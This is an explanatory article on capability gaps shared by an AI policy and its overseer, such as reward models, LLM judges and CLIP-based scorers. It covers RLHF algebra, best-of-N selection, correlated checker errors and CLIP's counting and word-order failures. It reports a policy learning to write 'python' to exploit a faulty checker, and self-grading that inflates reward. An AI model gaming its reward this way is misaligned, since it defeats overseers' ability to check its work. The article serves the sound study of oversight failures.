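# Capability gaps shared by a policy and its overseer

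## What a shared gap is and what it does to training

A shared gap is something an AI system gets wrong and its overseer cannot check. For example, if an image generator is asked for five apples and draws four, a scoring program that cannot count may still give the picture a good score. Training then has no signal to correct the mistake.

AI systems now do a large share of this checking. Language models grade benchmarks, filter training data, supply the rewards for training and monitor how other models behave in use, mostly because they are cheaper, faster and more plentiful than human annotators. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, point out that all such schemes assume, almost always without testing it, that the checker and the model it checks fail on different cases. When both fail on the same case, they agree, so the check appears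 to have succeeded.

### Policy, overseer and five apples

The *policy* is the model being trained or examined. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A policy is a probability distribution over possible outputs. Given the prompt "five apples on a table", an image generator draws a different picture each time, and some pictures are more likely than others. Suppose 30% of its pictures show five apples and 70% show four.

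The *overseer* is whatever scores or approves the policy's outputs. It can be a person, a program or another model, such as a *reward model*, which learns from human preferences. Annotators choose the better of two pictures made for the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score each picture so that the difference between the scores predicts the choice. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer picture A to picture B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, giving a probability of one half when the scores are equal.

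That procedure doesn't require the reward model to count the apples. If the picture that better matches the prompt is usually also the prettier one, a reward model can predict the annotators' choices quite well from lighting and composition. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang et al., 2026) describes this shortcut, and several widely used reward models score near chance on one of its counting tests.

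A *judge* is a general-purpose model that a developer prompts to grade another model's output (for example, "Does this picture show five apples?"). A judge that grades pictures has to be a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and answers in text.

Developers use the overseer's scores in two main ways. One is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017 and which changes the policy itself. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collect human evaluations of the policy's outputs, fit a reward model that imitates the evaluations, and adjust the policy until the reward model scores its outputs highly. The last step uses only the reward model's scores, so a property that the reward model did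 not learn is missing from the training signal even if every annotator could see it. Where a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic or code that has tests, developers often drop the reward model and reward whatever passes the check.

*Best-of-N* leaves the policy as it is. The generator draws N pictures, the overseer scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Both uses assume a good enough overseer, which becomes harder to provide as models improve. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people or weaker models supervise more capable systems. Many of these methods have one model check or argue against another, so shared gaps matter to the field.

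### Who can tell four from five

An agent *separates* two inputs if it can respond to them differently, and *conflates* them if it cannot. What happens to the missing apple depends on whether the policy and the overseer each separate four apples from five.

If the scorer can count but the generator doesn't reliably draw the right number of apples, training can correct the generator. Pictures with five apples score higher than pictures with four, so each update makes the generator slightly more likely to draw five. This works only if the generator already draws five apples at least occasionally. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of training mathematically and shows that a right answer with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because there is nothing to reinforce.

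If the abilities are reversed, the generator can draw four or five as required, but the scorer cannot tell which it drew. Training then favours whichever number earns more reward for some other reason, and the policy is able to produce that number. This requires no intention, because training makes high-scoring outputs more likely regardless of why they scored well.

How much a shared gap harms training depends much more on the kind of error than on the overseer's error rate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one, the experimenters flipped the reward on 40% of mathematics questions at random, and the policy still improved from about 5% to 72% on the test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another, Egashira and colleagues made the checker for some arithmetic tasks accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy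 fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, because the policy could learn to trigger this error by writing "python", which it can't do with random errors.

In the remaining case, the shared gap, neither the generator nor the scorer can reliably tell four from five. The generator draws four by default, the scorer approves, and the average score looks good. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare (2026)* describes a medical example in which a judge built on a GPT model may give high marks to clinical text from another GPT model because neither reliably recognises the errors in it.

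The extreme case is a policy that serves as its own overseer. *Soft-SVeRL (2026)* suggests this is risky because the outputs a model produces most easily may also be the ones it grades with the most misplaced confidence. When the same weights produce and grade the answers, the reward can rise through better answers or more lenient grading, and ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two. In the paper's experiment, naive training of this kind lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test by about 19 points over 400 steps.

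The overseer's scores can go up in all of these arrangements, so we can't use them to tell which one holds. We can tell with a *held-out check*, a test of correctness that neither the policy nor the overseer can see or optimise against. In the apple example, a person could count the apples in a hundred pictures by hand.

A shared gap is a property of a pair of systems, not of either one alone. The same scorer might do no harm when paired with a generator that always draws the right number. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the related result that one reward model can give well-spread scores to one policy's likely outputs and nearly identical scores to another's. A benchmark that tests reward models on their own will miss this difference.

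### Ability, evidence and the question

An overseer that passes a four-apple picture may do so for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ as well.

The overseer may lack the ability to count what is in the picture. In that case, changing how the picture is shown or how the question is worded won't produce a correct count, and only a different overseer, or more training for this one, will help.

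An overseer may have the ability to judge a task but lack the evidence. If software crops the picture before scoring and cuts off the side of the table where a fifth apple would lie, even a perfect counter will fail. Casper and colleagues distinguish missing information from missing ability in human evaluators. They class the first among the tractable problems of RLHF, and people's inability to judge very difficult work among the fundamental ones. Their example of missing information is a robot hand that learned to move in front of an object instead of grasping it, because the two looked alike to annotators on a flat screen.

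Or the overseer may have both the ability and the evidence, but the question fails to draw the ability out, as can happen with counting. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, showed four vision-language models pictures of one to nine objects and trained small classifiers, known as probes, on the models' internal activations. The probes could often read off the correct count even when the model gave a wrong one. To test whether this internal information affects the model's answers, the researchers shifted the activations in the direction the probe associated with the correct count. This raised accuracy on all four of their synthetic datasets, while shifts in random directions lowered it. They then trained a detector to predict wrong answers from the activations, and asked the model again only in those cases, which raised accuracy by up to 15.6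 percentage points without changing the model's weights. The detector was trained on pictures with known counts, so the method still needs a source of correct counts to begin with.

A better question does not always close a gap of this kind. *Cherry-pick Override (2026)* studies judges that receive evidence both for and against a claim. Their instructions allow the verdict "conflicting", but the judges tend to pick a side. Two of the judges could identify the conflict when asked about it separately. But when the experimenters had the judge write out its reading of both sides before deciding, most of the one-sided verdicts remained. So a judge can state a piece of information when asked and still not use it in the grade.

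The errors a judge catches also depend on how much of a response it grades at once. *Time to REFLECT (2026)* compares GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1 Pro as judges of research agents, grading either single steps and passages or the whole response. The judges are better at catching omitted evidence and stalled steps when they grade piece by piece, and better at noticing that an answer has drifted off topic when they grade the whole. A developer who tried only one format would wrongly attribute some missed errors to a lack of ability in the judge.

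Tools can make a gap even harder to interpret. *Give the Model a Finger (2026)* tested vision-language models with simple aids for marking what they had already counted. One mid-range model went from guessing to counting fifty dots exactly, so its gap had been a matter of method. Most of the others stayed the same or got worse. Their results are less conclusive, since a model may fail with a tool because it cannot count or because it cannot use the tool.

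The sensible order is to check the evidence first, because that takes little effort, then vary the question, and conclude provisionally that an ability is missing only after several kinds of question have failed.

### Mahran's partition account

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) formalizes conflation by sorting all the inputs an agent might receive into cells, so that two inputs share a cell exactly when the agent cannot tell them apart. These cells form the agent's *partition*. A sharp agent has more and smaller cells than a coarse one.

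An agent therefore gives the same verdict on every input in a cell, because it computes the verdict from what it perceives and it perceives those inputs as the same. If a scorer can't distinguish a picture of four apples from an otherwise similar picture of five, it gives both the same score, and refining the scoring rule it applies to what it perceives can't change that.

Mahran's worked example is a judge of mathematical solutions. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possible solutions. The judge's rubric covers only the final answer, so its partition has ten cells, each holding one valid and one flawed solution with the same answer. A longer rubric will not separate the two if every line still concerns the final answer.

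The same rule applies to the policy. A generator that conflates the prompts "four apples" and "five apples" responds to both in the same way. If it always draws the same picture, it must fail at least one prompt, since no picture satisfies both. If it draws at random, it can satisfy both by chance. For example, if it draws five apples 30% of the time and four apples 70% of the time for either prompt, it satisfies both on 21% of tries (0.3 × 0.7). Mahran shows that no agent that conflates two such inputs can satisfy both more than 25% of the time.

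An agent also cannot discover its own gap from inputs that arrive separately. If the scorer sees the four-apple picture on Monday and the five-apple picture on Tuesday, any report it makes about itself will be the same on both days, because it perceives no difference between the two. Both pictures side by side make up a new input, however, and the scorer may well notice a difference there that it misses when it sees them one at a time.

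Adding an overseer increases what the group can tell apart only if the new overseer separates some pair of inputs that all the existing members conflate. In the worked example, a second judge that reads only the reasoning has two cells to the first judge's ten, but together they separate all twenty solutions. Adding ten more copies of the answer-reading judge would not help, and neither would asking the same judge ten times and taking a vote.

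The account assumes that a system always gives the same response to the same input and keeps no memory between inputs. If the system samples at random, the random seed counts as part of the input. The account also treats discrimination as all or nothing, although real scorers discriminate by degrees. A scorer that scores five-apple pictures 0.02 higher on average, with a lot of scatter, neither separates nor conflates in Mahran's exact sense, and he leaves open how far the results extend to such cases.

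Mahran acknowledges a further difficulty, which is that any route by which an input can affect the response counts as perception, including word-for-word copying. A language model that can repeat its prompt therefore distinguishes every prompt from every other, even if it understands none of them. On this strict reading, modern models rarely conflate texts, and most of their errors are failures to use a distinction they do draw. The theorems still hold, but they don't by themselves show whether a given judge misses an error because it perceives two different inputs as the same or because the question was badly put. Training is the same in either case, because the policy receives only the score and its training depends on whether right outputs score higher than wrong ones.

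### The odds after training

The size of the effect follows from a standard formula. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the generator draws picture y before training, π(y) for the probability afterwards, and r(y) for the overseer's score. RLHF looks for the π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term penalizes change. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained policy's own outputs. It is zero if training has changed nothing and grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. β sets the strength of the penalty. Su and colleagues write the objective in this form for image generators, and Razin and colleagues do so for language models.

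*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity (2026)* gives a short derivation of the best π. The probabilities have to add up to one, so add a multiplier λ for that constraint, then set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β × (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Now solve for π(y). Everything that does not depend on y collapses into one constant Z, which makes the probabilities sum to one:

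π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

So training multiplies each picture's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the same formula differently, by showing that the objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the policy and the distribution the formula gives, so no other policy can do better.

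Next, sort the pictures into right ones, with five apples, and wrong ones, with four. Suppose for the moment that all right pictures get one score and all wrong pictures get another. Add up the probabilities on each side and divide. Z cancels, and what remains is

odds of right after training = odds of right before × exp((r(right) − r(wrong)) / β)

If 30% of the pictures are right at the start, the odds of a right picture are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If the scorer gives right and wrong pictures the same score, the exponent is zero, the factor is 1, and the share stays at 30% however small β is, that is, however strongly training optimizes for the score. If wrong pictures score 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, the factor is exp(−2), or about 0.135. The odds fall to 0.058 and the share of right pictures to about 5.5%.

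A scorer that cannot count can still prefer the wrong number, because pictures of four apples and pictures of five differ in other ways. Four apples might sit in a neat square where five look crowded, and a scorer that favours tidy composition would then score the picture of four higher without detecting the number.

| How the overseer scores | Right after training (β = 0.1) | Right with best-of-8 |
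|---|---|---|
| Right pictures 1.0 higher | 99.99% | 94% |
| Right pictures 0.2 higher | 76% | 94% |
| No difference | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong pictures 0.2 higher | 5.5% | below 0.01% |

Real scores vary within each group, so the same algebra replaces exp(r(right)/β) with the average of exp(r/β) over the right pictures, and likewise for the wrong ones. If the scores have the same distribution in both groups, the odds do not change and the 30% result holds exactly. Equal average scores are not enough, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. For example, if both groups have the same average and their scores follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the right pictures and 0.1 for the wrong ones, the share of right pictures falls to about 23% at β = 0.1.

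The formula describes where training would end up under ideal conditions. Rad and colleagues study how accuracy changes along the way when a checker can only accept or reject outputs. They define J as the rate at which the checker accepts right outputs minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In their model, accuracy rises towards 100% when J is positive, falls towards zero when J is negative, and doesn't move systematically in either direction when J = 0. They tested this on Python programming tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, and accuracy switched from improving to declining at J = 0, as predicted. A scorer that accepts four apples as readily as five has J = 0 for the count, however well it judges everything else.

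The mechanism is easy to see in GRPO, a common training algorithm that draws a group of outputs for each prompt and rewards each one according to how far its score is above the group's average. Gupta and Joshi note that if all the outputs, say eight pictures, get the same score, the group gives no gradient, meaning no direction in which to adjust the policy. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the less a reward model's scores vary across likely outputs, the longer any improvement takes, even if the model ranks every pair correctly. But their theorem concerns the total variation in scores, and a scorer that cannot count may still give pictures very different scores based on lighting and colour. Training then quickly produces better-lit apples and raises the score without making the number of apples more accurate.

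An overseer that shares the policy's misconception is worse than an indifferent one, because it marks down the right answer. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which the experimenters replaced some or all of the answer key with a model's own wrong answers. Accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks dropped by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong in this way, and by 9.8 points when all of it was. A correction that works against random errors failed here, even when the experimenters supplied the true error rates.

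The "stays at 30%" result has two qualifications. Dymetman argues that a real policy usually cannot represent the ideal distribution, and that as β shrinks, training tends to concentrate on a few accepted outputs instead of keeping their original proportions. If the overseer accepts fours and fives alike, those few outputs could be mostly fours or mostly fives, and the score does not determine which.

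The other qualification is that the formula treats each prompt separately, while a real generator uses the same weights for all of them. *Wrong the Same Way (2026)* examines a checker that rejects a particular error on some prompts and misses it on others. When the base model was about equally prone to the error on every prompt, training on the prompts where the checker rejected it made it less common on all of them, including those where the checker missed it. When the checker missed the error on every prompt, training no longer had this effect, and at a higher learning rate the error became more common. By the same logic, a scorer that can count cars but not apples might still help the generator with apples, whereas one that cannot count anything would not.

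### Choosing the best of eight

With a perfect scorer, best-of-N fails only if all eight pictures are wrong. The probability of that is 0.7 to the power of 8, or about 6%, so the user gets five apples about 94% of the time. If the scorer can't detect the difference, the choice among the eight is random with respect to the number of apples, and the user gets five apples 30% of the time, the same as if the generator had drawn one picture. Using sixteen pictures raises the chance to 99.7% with the perfect scorer, but with the other scorer it only makes the chosen picture prettier and the chance stays at 30%.

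Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a small, consistent advantage for the right pictures helps as much as a large one. The same is true of a disadvantage. If wrong pictures always score slightly higher, the user gets a picture of five apples only when all eight pictures show five, which happens about once in 15,000 tries.

A judge that answers only yes or no and is somewhat better than chance falls between these cases. Suppose it accepts 90% of five-apple pictures and 60% of four-apple pictures, and the system picks at random among those it accepts. Then 39% of accepted pictures are right (0.27 out of 0.69). Eight draws almost always include a picture the judge accepts, so the system is already right 39% of the time, and eighty draws would not improve that.

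### When two checkers agree

A natural response to a weak overseer is to add a second one and trust only what both accept. This helps less the more often the two make the same mistakes.

*False agreement* is the event in which two systems both accept the same false claim. Take a set of claims that are all false, for instance "this picture shows five apples" attached to pictures of four. Let p₁ be the share of these claims that one system wrongly accepts, and p₂ the share that the other wrongly accepts. *Error correlation*, written ρ, measures how far the two err on the same items beyond what their separate error rates predict. By definition it is the covariance of the two errors divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is FA − p₁p₂, where FA is the rate of false agreement, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no event with probability p is √(p(1−p)). Rearranging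 gives the identity that Gorbett and colleagues use:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1−p₁)) × √(p₂(1−p₂))

The part before the plus sign is the overlap that two independent systems would have by chance, and the rest comes from correlation. Two systems cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes, so FA is at most min(p₁, p₂).

If two systems have error rates of 10% and 5% and err independently, they both accept 0.5% of false claims. If the more accurate system errs only where the other does too, they both accept 5%. Out of a thousand four-apple pictures, five errors would get past both checks in the first case and fifty in the second, though each checker's own accuracy is the same in both. Errors can't be perfectly correlated when the error rates differ. The maximum correlation here is about 0.69, so a value that sounds moderate can mean that the second check is close to useless.

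Gorbett and colleagues apply the identity to two models that judge the same fixed claims, and they expect errors to correlate more when one model judges what another has written. The same arithmetic applies in that case if producing a false claim counts as accepting it. Suppose the policy errs on 10% of items and the overseer on 5%. The overseer lets through 5% of the policy's mistakes if their errors are independent, and 50% if all its errors fall on items the policy also gets wrong. The overseer's error rate alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

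A checker whose errors are independent of the first system's can be much less accurate than one whose errors are correlated, and still do as well. At a correlation of 0.5, the 10% system and the 5% system falsely agree on about 3.8% of false claims. If an independent checker replaced the 5% system, it could err on 38% of false claims and the pair would do no worse. But a checker chosen for being different may be so much less accurate that the pair falsely agrees more often. Researchers have found that real models' errors correlate, so the calculation for independent systems usually underestimates false agreement.

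## CLIP as both the text encoder and the scorer of image generators

In 2022 and 2023, many image generators used a model called CLIP to encode their prompts, and researchers often used CLIP to score the images too. If CLIP didn't distinguish a table with few cups from a table with many, the generator could draw the wrong number of cups and the score would not reveal the error.

### What CLIP learns from captions

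CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it at OpenAI on 400 million captioned images from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Researchers call these vectors *embeddings* and compare them by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

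Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pictures with their captions. For every picture, CLIP has to pick out the right caption from the whole batch, and for every caption the right picture. Write s(i, j) for the cosine between picture i and caption j. Training tries to make this quantity small for each picture i:

−log( exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) )

The sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ is a learned number that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the result. The quantity is close to zero when a picture is much closer to its own caption than to any other.

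Radford and colleagues trained CLIP to match whole captions to pictures because this task is easy. They had first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than a model that predicted only which words occurred, regardless of order. Matching captions to pictures was about four times more efficient than predicting which words occurred.

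Matching pictures to captions within a batch seldom depends on number or word order. An encoder can usually match a photograph of a horse eating grass by registering "horse" and "grass", because few other captions in the batch mention both. The count in "five apples on a table" matters only if the batch also contains something like "four apples on a table". An encoder that conflates those two captions can't get its loss on the picture below log 2, or about 0.69. But if only one picture in a thousand has such a competing caption, the conflation adds about 0.0007 to the average loss, so training does very little to correct it.

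*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested how well CLIP and similar models use word order. A *bag of words* is a text's words without their order. The models had to choose between a true caption and the same caption with two parts swapped, such as "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP scored 62% when the swap exchanged the attributes of two objects, 61% on verbs and 56% on spatial relations, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers also shuffled the words in two standard datasets for matching captions to pictures, and most models lost little accuracy, which explains why the usual benchmarks had not exposed the problem. *A Fistful of Words* (2021) trained a model on captions with the word order removed. That model found the right caption about 6 percentage points less often than a model trained on intact captions,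 and only about 1 point less often after both had further training on the task.

The same kind of training can teach word order if the batch includes reordered captions as wrong answers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further, pairing each caption with a copy that had some words swapped, so that ignoring order raised the training loss on every picture. Accuracy at picking the original caption over four reordered versions rose from 46% to 86% on one dataset, and accuracy on relations rose from 63% to 81%.

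### One model on both sides

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed CLIP as a grader, originally for captions that a computer had written for a photograph. With c for the embedding of the caption and v for that of the picture, the score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to stretch the scale, because the cosines that Hessel and colleagues observed ran only from about 0 to 0.4. It agreed with human ratings slightly better than the best earlier metrics, which needed human-written captions for comparison. Hessel and colleagues also tested whether it could detect mistakes, using captions with one noun phrase replaced, such as "bicycle" by "motorcycle". It scored the true caption higher 87% of the time. Naming the wrong object is the kind of mistake that CLIP's training penalises most. The test did not include captions that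 gave the wrong number of objects or swapped two objects.

Researchers on image generation reversed the metric, using it to grade the picture against a fixed text. Meanwhile, generators had come to depend on CLIP as their text encoder. *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026) recounts that Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator, popularised this design. Such a generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps, using the text encoder's output as a guide to what the picture should contain.

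Suppose CLIP gives "a table with few cups" and "a table with many cups" nearly the same embedding. The generator then receives nearly the same guidance for both prompts and tends to draw similar tables. CLIPScore also compares the picture with nearly the same vector for both prompts, so the wrong table scores about as well as the right one, and best-of-N selection with CLIPScore would not correct the number of cups. *Setting the Stage* (2025) gives an example involving position, where a CLIP-based metric scored a picture highly because it contained the right objects, even though they were in the wrong arrangement.

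A generator can learn to extract information from CLIP's text encoder that CLIPScore misses, because CLIPScore uses only the cosine between the text and picture embeddings. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) had CLIP choose between "orange square and blue triangle" and the same caption with the colours swapped. It scored between 50% and 56% on three synthetic datasets. Yet simple probes trained on the picture embeddings alone could name the colour of a given object at least 95% of the time, and probes on the text embeddings did even better. So each encoder distinguishes the two arrangements, but the cosine comparison loses that information. A linear transformation of the text embeddings recovered part of it. CLIPScore can therefore have a gap with colours that a generator built on the same encoder need not share.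 The paper did not test position or negation.

### MultiMon

Each of these tests began with someone who suspected a particular weakness. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces MultiMon, a system for finding weaknesses that nobody had listed in advance. It looks for *erroneous agreement*, in which two prompts with different meanings produce the same output, so the output is wrong for at least one of them.

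MultiMon starts by searching a large collection of sentences, such as the 616,767 captions in MS-COCO, a standard set of photographs described by people. Those captions form about 190 billion possible pairs. MultiMon compares the sentences in each pair twice, once with CLIP's text encoder and once with DistilRoBERTa, a language model that serves as the reference. It discards every pair whose similarity under the reference is 0.7 or more, since those sentences may mean the same thing. From the rest it takes the 150 pairs that CLIP encodes most alike, which is as many as would fit in the prompt for the next step. The search takes little compute because it doesn't generate any images.

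In the second step, a language model reads the 150 pairs and describes the general kinds of mistake it finds. Tong and colleagues used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and asked it three times for each collection. The third step tests each description by giving GPT-4 only that description and having it write 82 new pairs that should fit. A new pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88.

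GPT-4 named 14 kinds of failure. The table gives ten of them, with pairs like those it wrote.

| Failure | Example of a pair | New pairs above 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | a car stopping / a car not stopping | 100% |
| Quantifiers | a bowl with many apples / with few apples | 98.7% |
| Time | opening a present / about to open a present | 96.2% |
| Who does what | a lion hunting a gazelle / the reverse | 91.5% |
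| Presence and absence | a sky with clouds / without clouds | 91.5% |
| Spatial relations | a cat on top of a car / underneath a car | 89.6% |
| Subtle differences | a slightly annoyed person / a furious person | 86.6% |
| Number | a painting with six birds / with eleven birds | 72.0% |
| Intensity | light rain / a heavy downpour | 62.5% |
| State of an action | a car driving / a parked car | 41.5% |

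The other four were near synonyms (65.9%), the age or gender of the subject (62.2%), attributes such as colour and size (35.3%) and words with two meanings (1.2%). The last is practically a false alarm, and the third step is meant to catch such cases.

CLIP embeddings of two prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.88 are still about 28 degrees apart, and a generator could in principle learn to use the difference. Tong and colleagues therefore checked the pictures that generators produced. They took 100 pairs of prompts from MultiMon and 100 from a baseline that started from random MS-COCO pairs and was otherwise the same. For each pair they picked one of four generators at random (three versions of Stable Diffusion, and Midjourney 5.1). Two of the researchers, who did not know where a pair came from, judged whether each picture matched the first prompt, the second or neither. At least one picture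 was wrong for 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs, against 20.5% for the baseline.

The threshold also came from these labels, since errors became markedly more common at a similarity of about 0.88. But part of the difference between 80.0% and 20.5% probably has little to do with CLIP, because MultiMon's pairs tend to differ in one detail, and a generator with any text encoder is more likely to get one detail wrong than to confuse two quite different scenes.

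Most of the discoveries depended on the scraped pairs, not just on what GPT-4 may have learned about CLIP's weaknesses in training. When Tong and colleagues left out the 150 pairs and asked GPT-4 for likely failures, it produced only 2 of the 14 (subtle differences and words with two meanings). New pairs written from those descriptions succeeded 29.3% of the time on average.

They also depended on the reference model, because a pair gets through the search only if CLIP encodes the two sentences alike and DistilRoBERTa does not. In Mahran's account, a second overseer adds something under the same condition. If DistilRoBERTa also placed "a lion hunting a gazelle" close to its reverse, the pair would score above 0.7 and MultiMon would discard it as a paraphrase. If CLIP were its own reference, the search could return only pairs with a CLIP similarity below 0.7, and none would meet the later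 threshold of 0.88.

The risk is real, because text-only models also have gaps. Tong and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT, which is closely related to the reference model, struggles with negation and large numbers. MultiMon could still find both kinds of failure in CLIP, because the reference only has to separate enough of these pairs to put examples among the 150 pairs given to GPT-4, which can then generalise from them. But examples of a property that the reference always misses would never reach GPT-4, so the absence of a failure from the list of 14 is weak evidence that CLIP does not have it.

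### Why captions leave these things out

The failures that MultiMon found involve details that people rarely mention when they describe a picture. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this *reporting bias* is the cause, and explains it through pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. Speakers try to be brief and relevant. Someone posting a photograph writes "a group of cats" because hardly any reader needs to know that there are six. "A cat left of a dog" draws attention to the arrangement for no reason, and it is ambiguous because "left" could mean the viewer's left or the dog's. Captions also don't mention what is absent, such as parrots in a picture of a cat and a dog.

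Kamath and colleagues searched LAION, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images, for keywords such as "left of", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. They then read samples to see how often the keyword described something visible in the picture. They also tested five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, by having each model choose the right caption for a picture.

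| Property | Share of LAION captions | OpenCLIP accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.1% | 26–31% | 25% |
| Number | 1.7% | 43–64% | 11% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 12–13% | 25% |
| Before and after | 0.2% | 52–59% | 50% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of the captions. Number is the most frequent of the four properties and the one that OpenCLIP handles best, although the pictures for that test came from LAION itself. Accuracy on negation is below chance because a model that ignores "not" picks a caption naming an attribute the object really has, which is a wrong answer in this test. Each picture has three wrong captions, such as "a photo of a car that is not red" for a red car, and one right caption that denies something false. The count for negation is probably somewhat low, since the only keywords were "not" and "n't", which miss captions with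 "without".

More data of the same kind did not help much. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and two billion pairs. Accuracy on spatial relations and on "before" and "after" did not improve with scale. Accuracy on negation improved very slightly, but the error rate stayed around 87%. Counting improved, but they extrapolate that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. A model trained with captions translated into English from other languages did a little better on negation and worse on the other three, so the omissions are not peculiar to English speakers.

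They propose asking annotators for the missing information. They gave paid annotators the same 100 photographs with different instructions. Under the original MS-COCO instructions, 23 of the 100 captions stated a number, 8 a spatial relation, 2 a negation and 2 something about before or after. Under instructions that asked for all four, the figures were 39, 14, 52 and 44. Requiring only longer captions produced more numbers and spatial relations, but no negation and nothing about time.

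There is less evidence that such captions would repair a model. Kamath and colleagues lacked the resources to build a full training set, so they gave a vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5, a small amount of extra training. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4% when 39% of the examples were about counting, and to 50.7% when the usual 7% were. This is a modest gain on one property, and they did not retrain CLIP or an image generator. They also warn against having another model write the captions. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training data, and many of its captions that mentioned a number or position got it wrong, for example by calling the right side left. A captioning model with the gap passes it on to the model trained on its captions.

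Reporting bias and CLIP's easy training task are compatible explanations, and each problem probably makes the other worse. Kamath and colleagues observe that when a caption includes a number or a position, it usually mentions the main objects first, which are enough to pick the right picture from the batch. Better captions might therefore achieve little unless the batch also contains pictures of the same objects that differ in that detail.

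*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) gives a more pessimistic, geometric explanation. According to Tran and Rossetto's summary in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), a single space shared by images and texts can faithfully represent only one of four things: basic descriptions, which attribute belongs to which object, spatial relations, or negation. If this is right, better training can reduce CLIP's errors, but no scorer that only takes the cosine of two embeddings can get all four right.

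### Encoders and metrics since 2023

Most successors to the generators that Tong and colleagues tested no longer rely on CLIP alone. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) traces the change. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, both from 2024, combine CLIP with T5, a language model trained on text. FLUX.2, from 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen-Image use a large language model instead. CLIP has not disappeared, however. *i1* (2026), which compared encoders within one generator design, got better results from recent relatives of T5 than from CLIP-style encoders, but the best combination included one of each.

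A better text encoder does not necessarily close the gap. Tong and colleagues took 27 prompts they had published as failures of CLIP-based systems and tried them on DeepFloyd, which uses T5, and on DALL-E 3, whose encoder is not public. Both failed on about 70% of the prompts. Using MultiMon on T5 itself, they found eight kinds of failure. Six resembled CLIP's, including errors with negation and with who does what to whom. The two new ones were confusion over pronouns and over the time of day.

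Spingarn and colleagues offer a possible reason. They replaced the embedding of each word in a prompt with its average over unrelated sentences that have the same word in the same position. This removes the encoder's information about how the words relate and keeps only their identities and positions. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 followed prompts about as well as before, even prompts about number and position. The generator itself seems to infer the sentence structure, so a more capable encoder may supply information that the generator doesn't use. Gemma-3, a vision-language model, graded the results by comparing the pictures made with and without averaging. If Gemma-3 can't count reliably, it could have missed some of the errors in number that averaging caused.

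Metrics have changed as well. GenEval, a common benchmark, uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects in each picture. Its successor, GenEval 2, has a vision-language model answer separate questions about the picture. CLIPScore is still used, and *LogicVal* (2026), a benchmark of prompts with several logical constraints, lists it among three widely used metrics. *LogicVal* had to use a version of CLIP that accepts long texts, because the original cuts off prompts after 76 tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers also built two reward models, HPS and PickScore, from CLIP.

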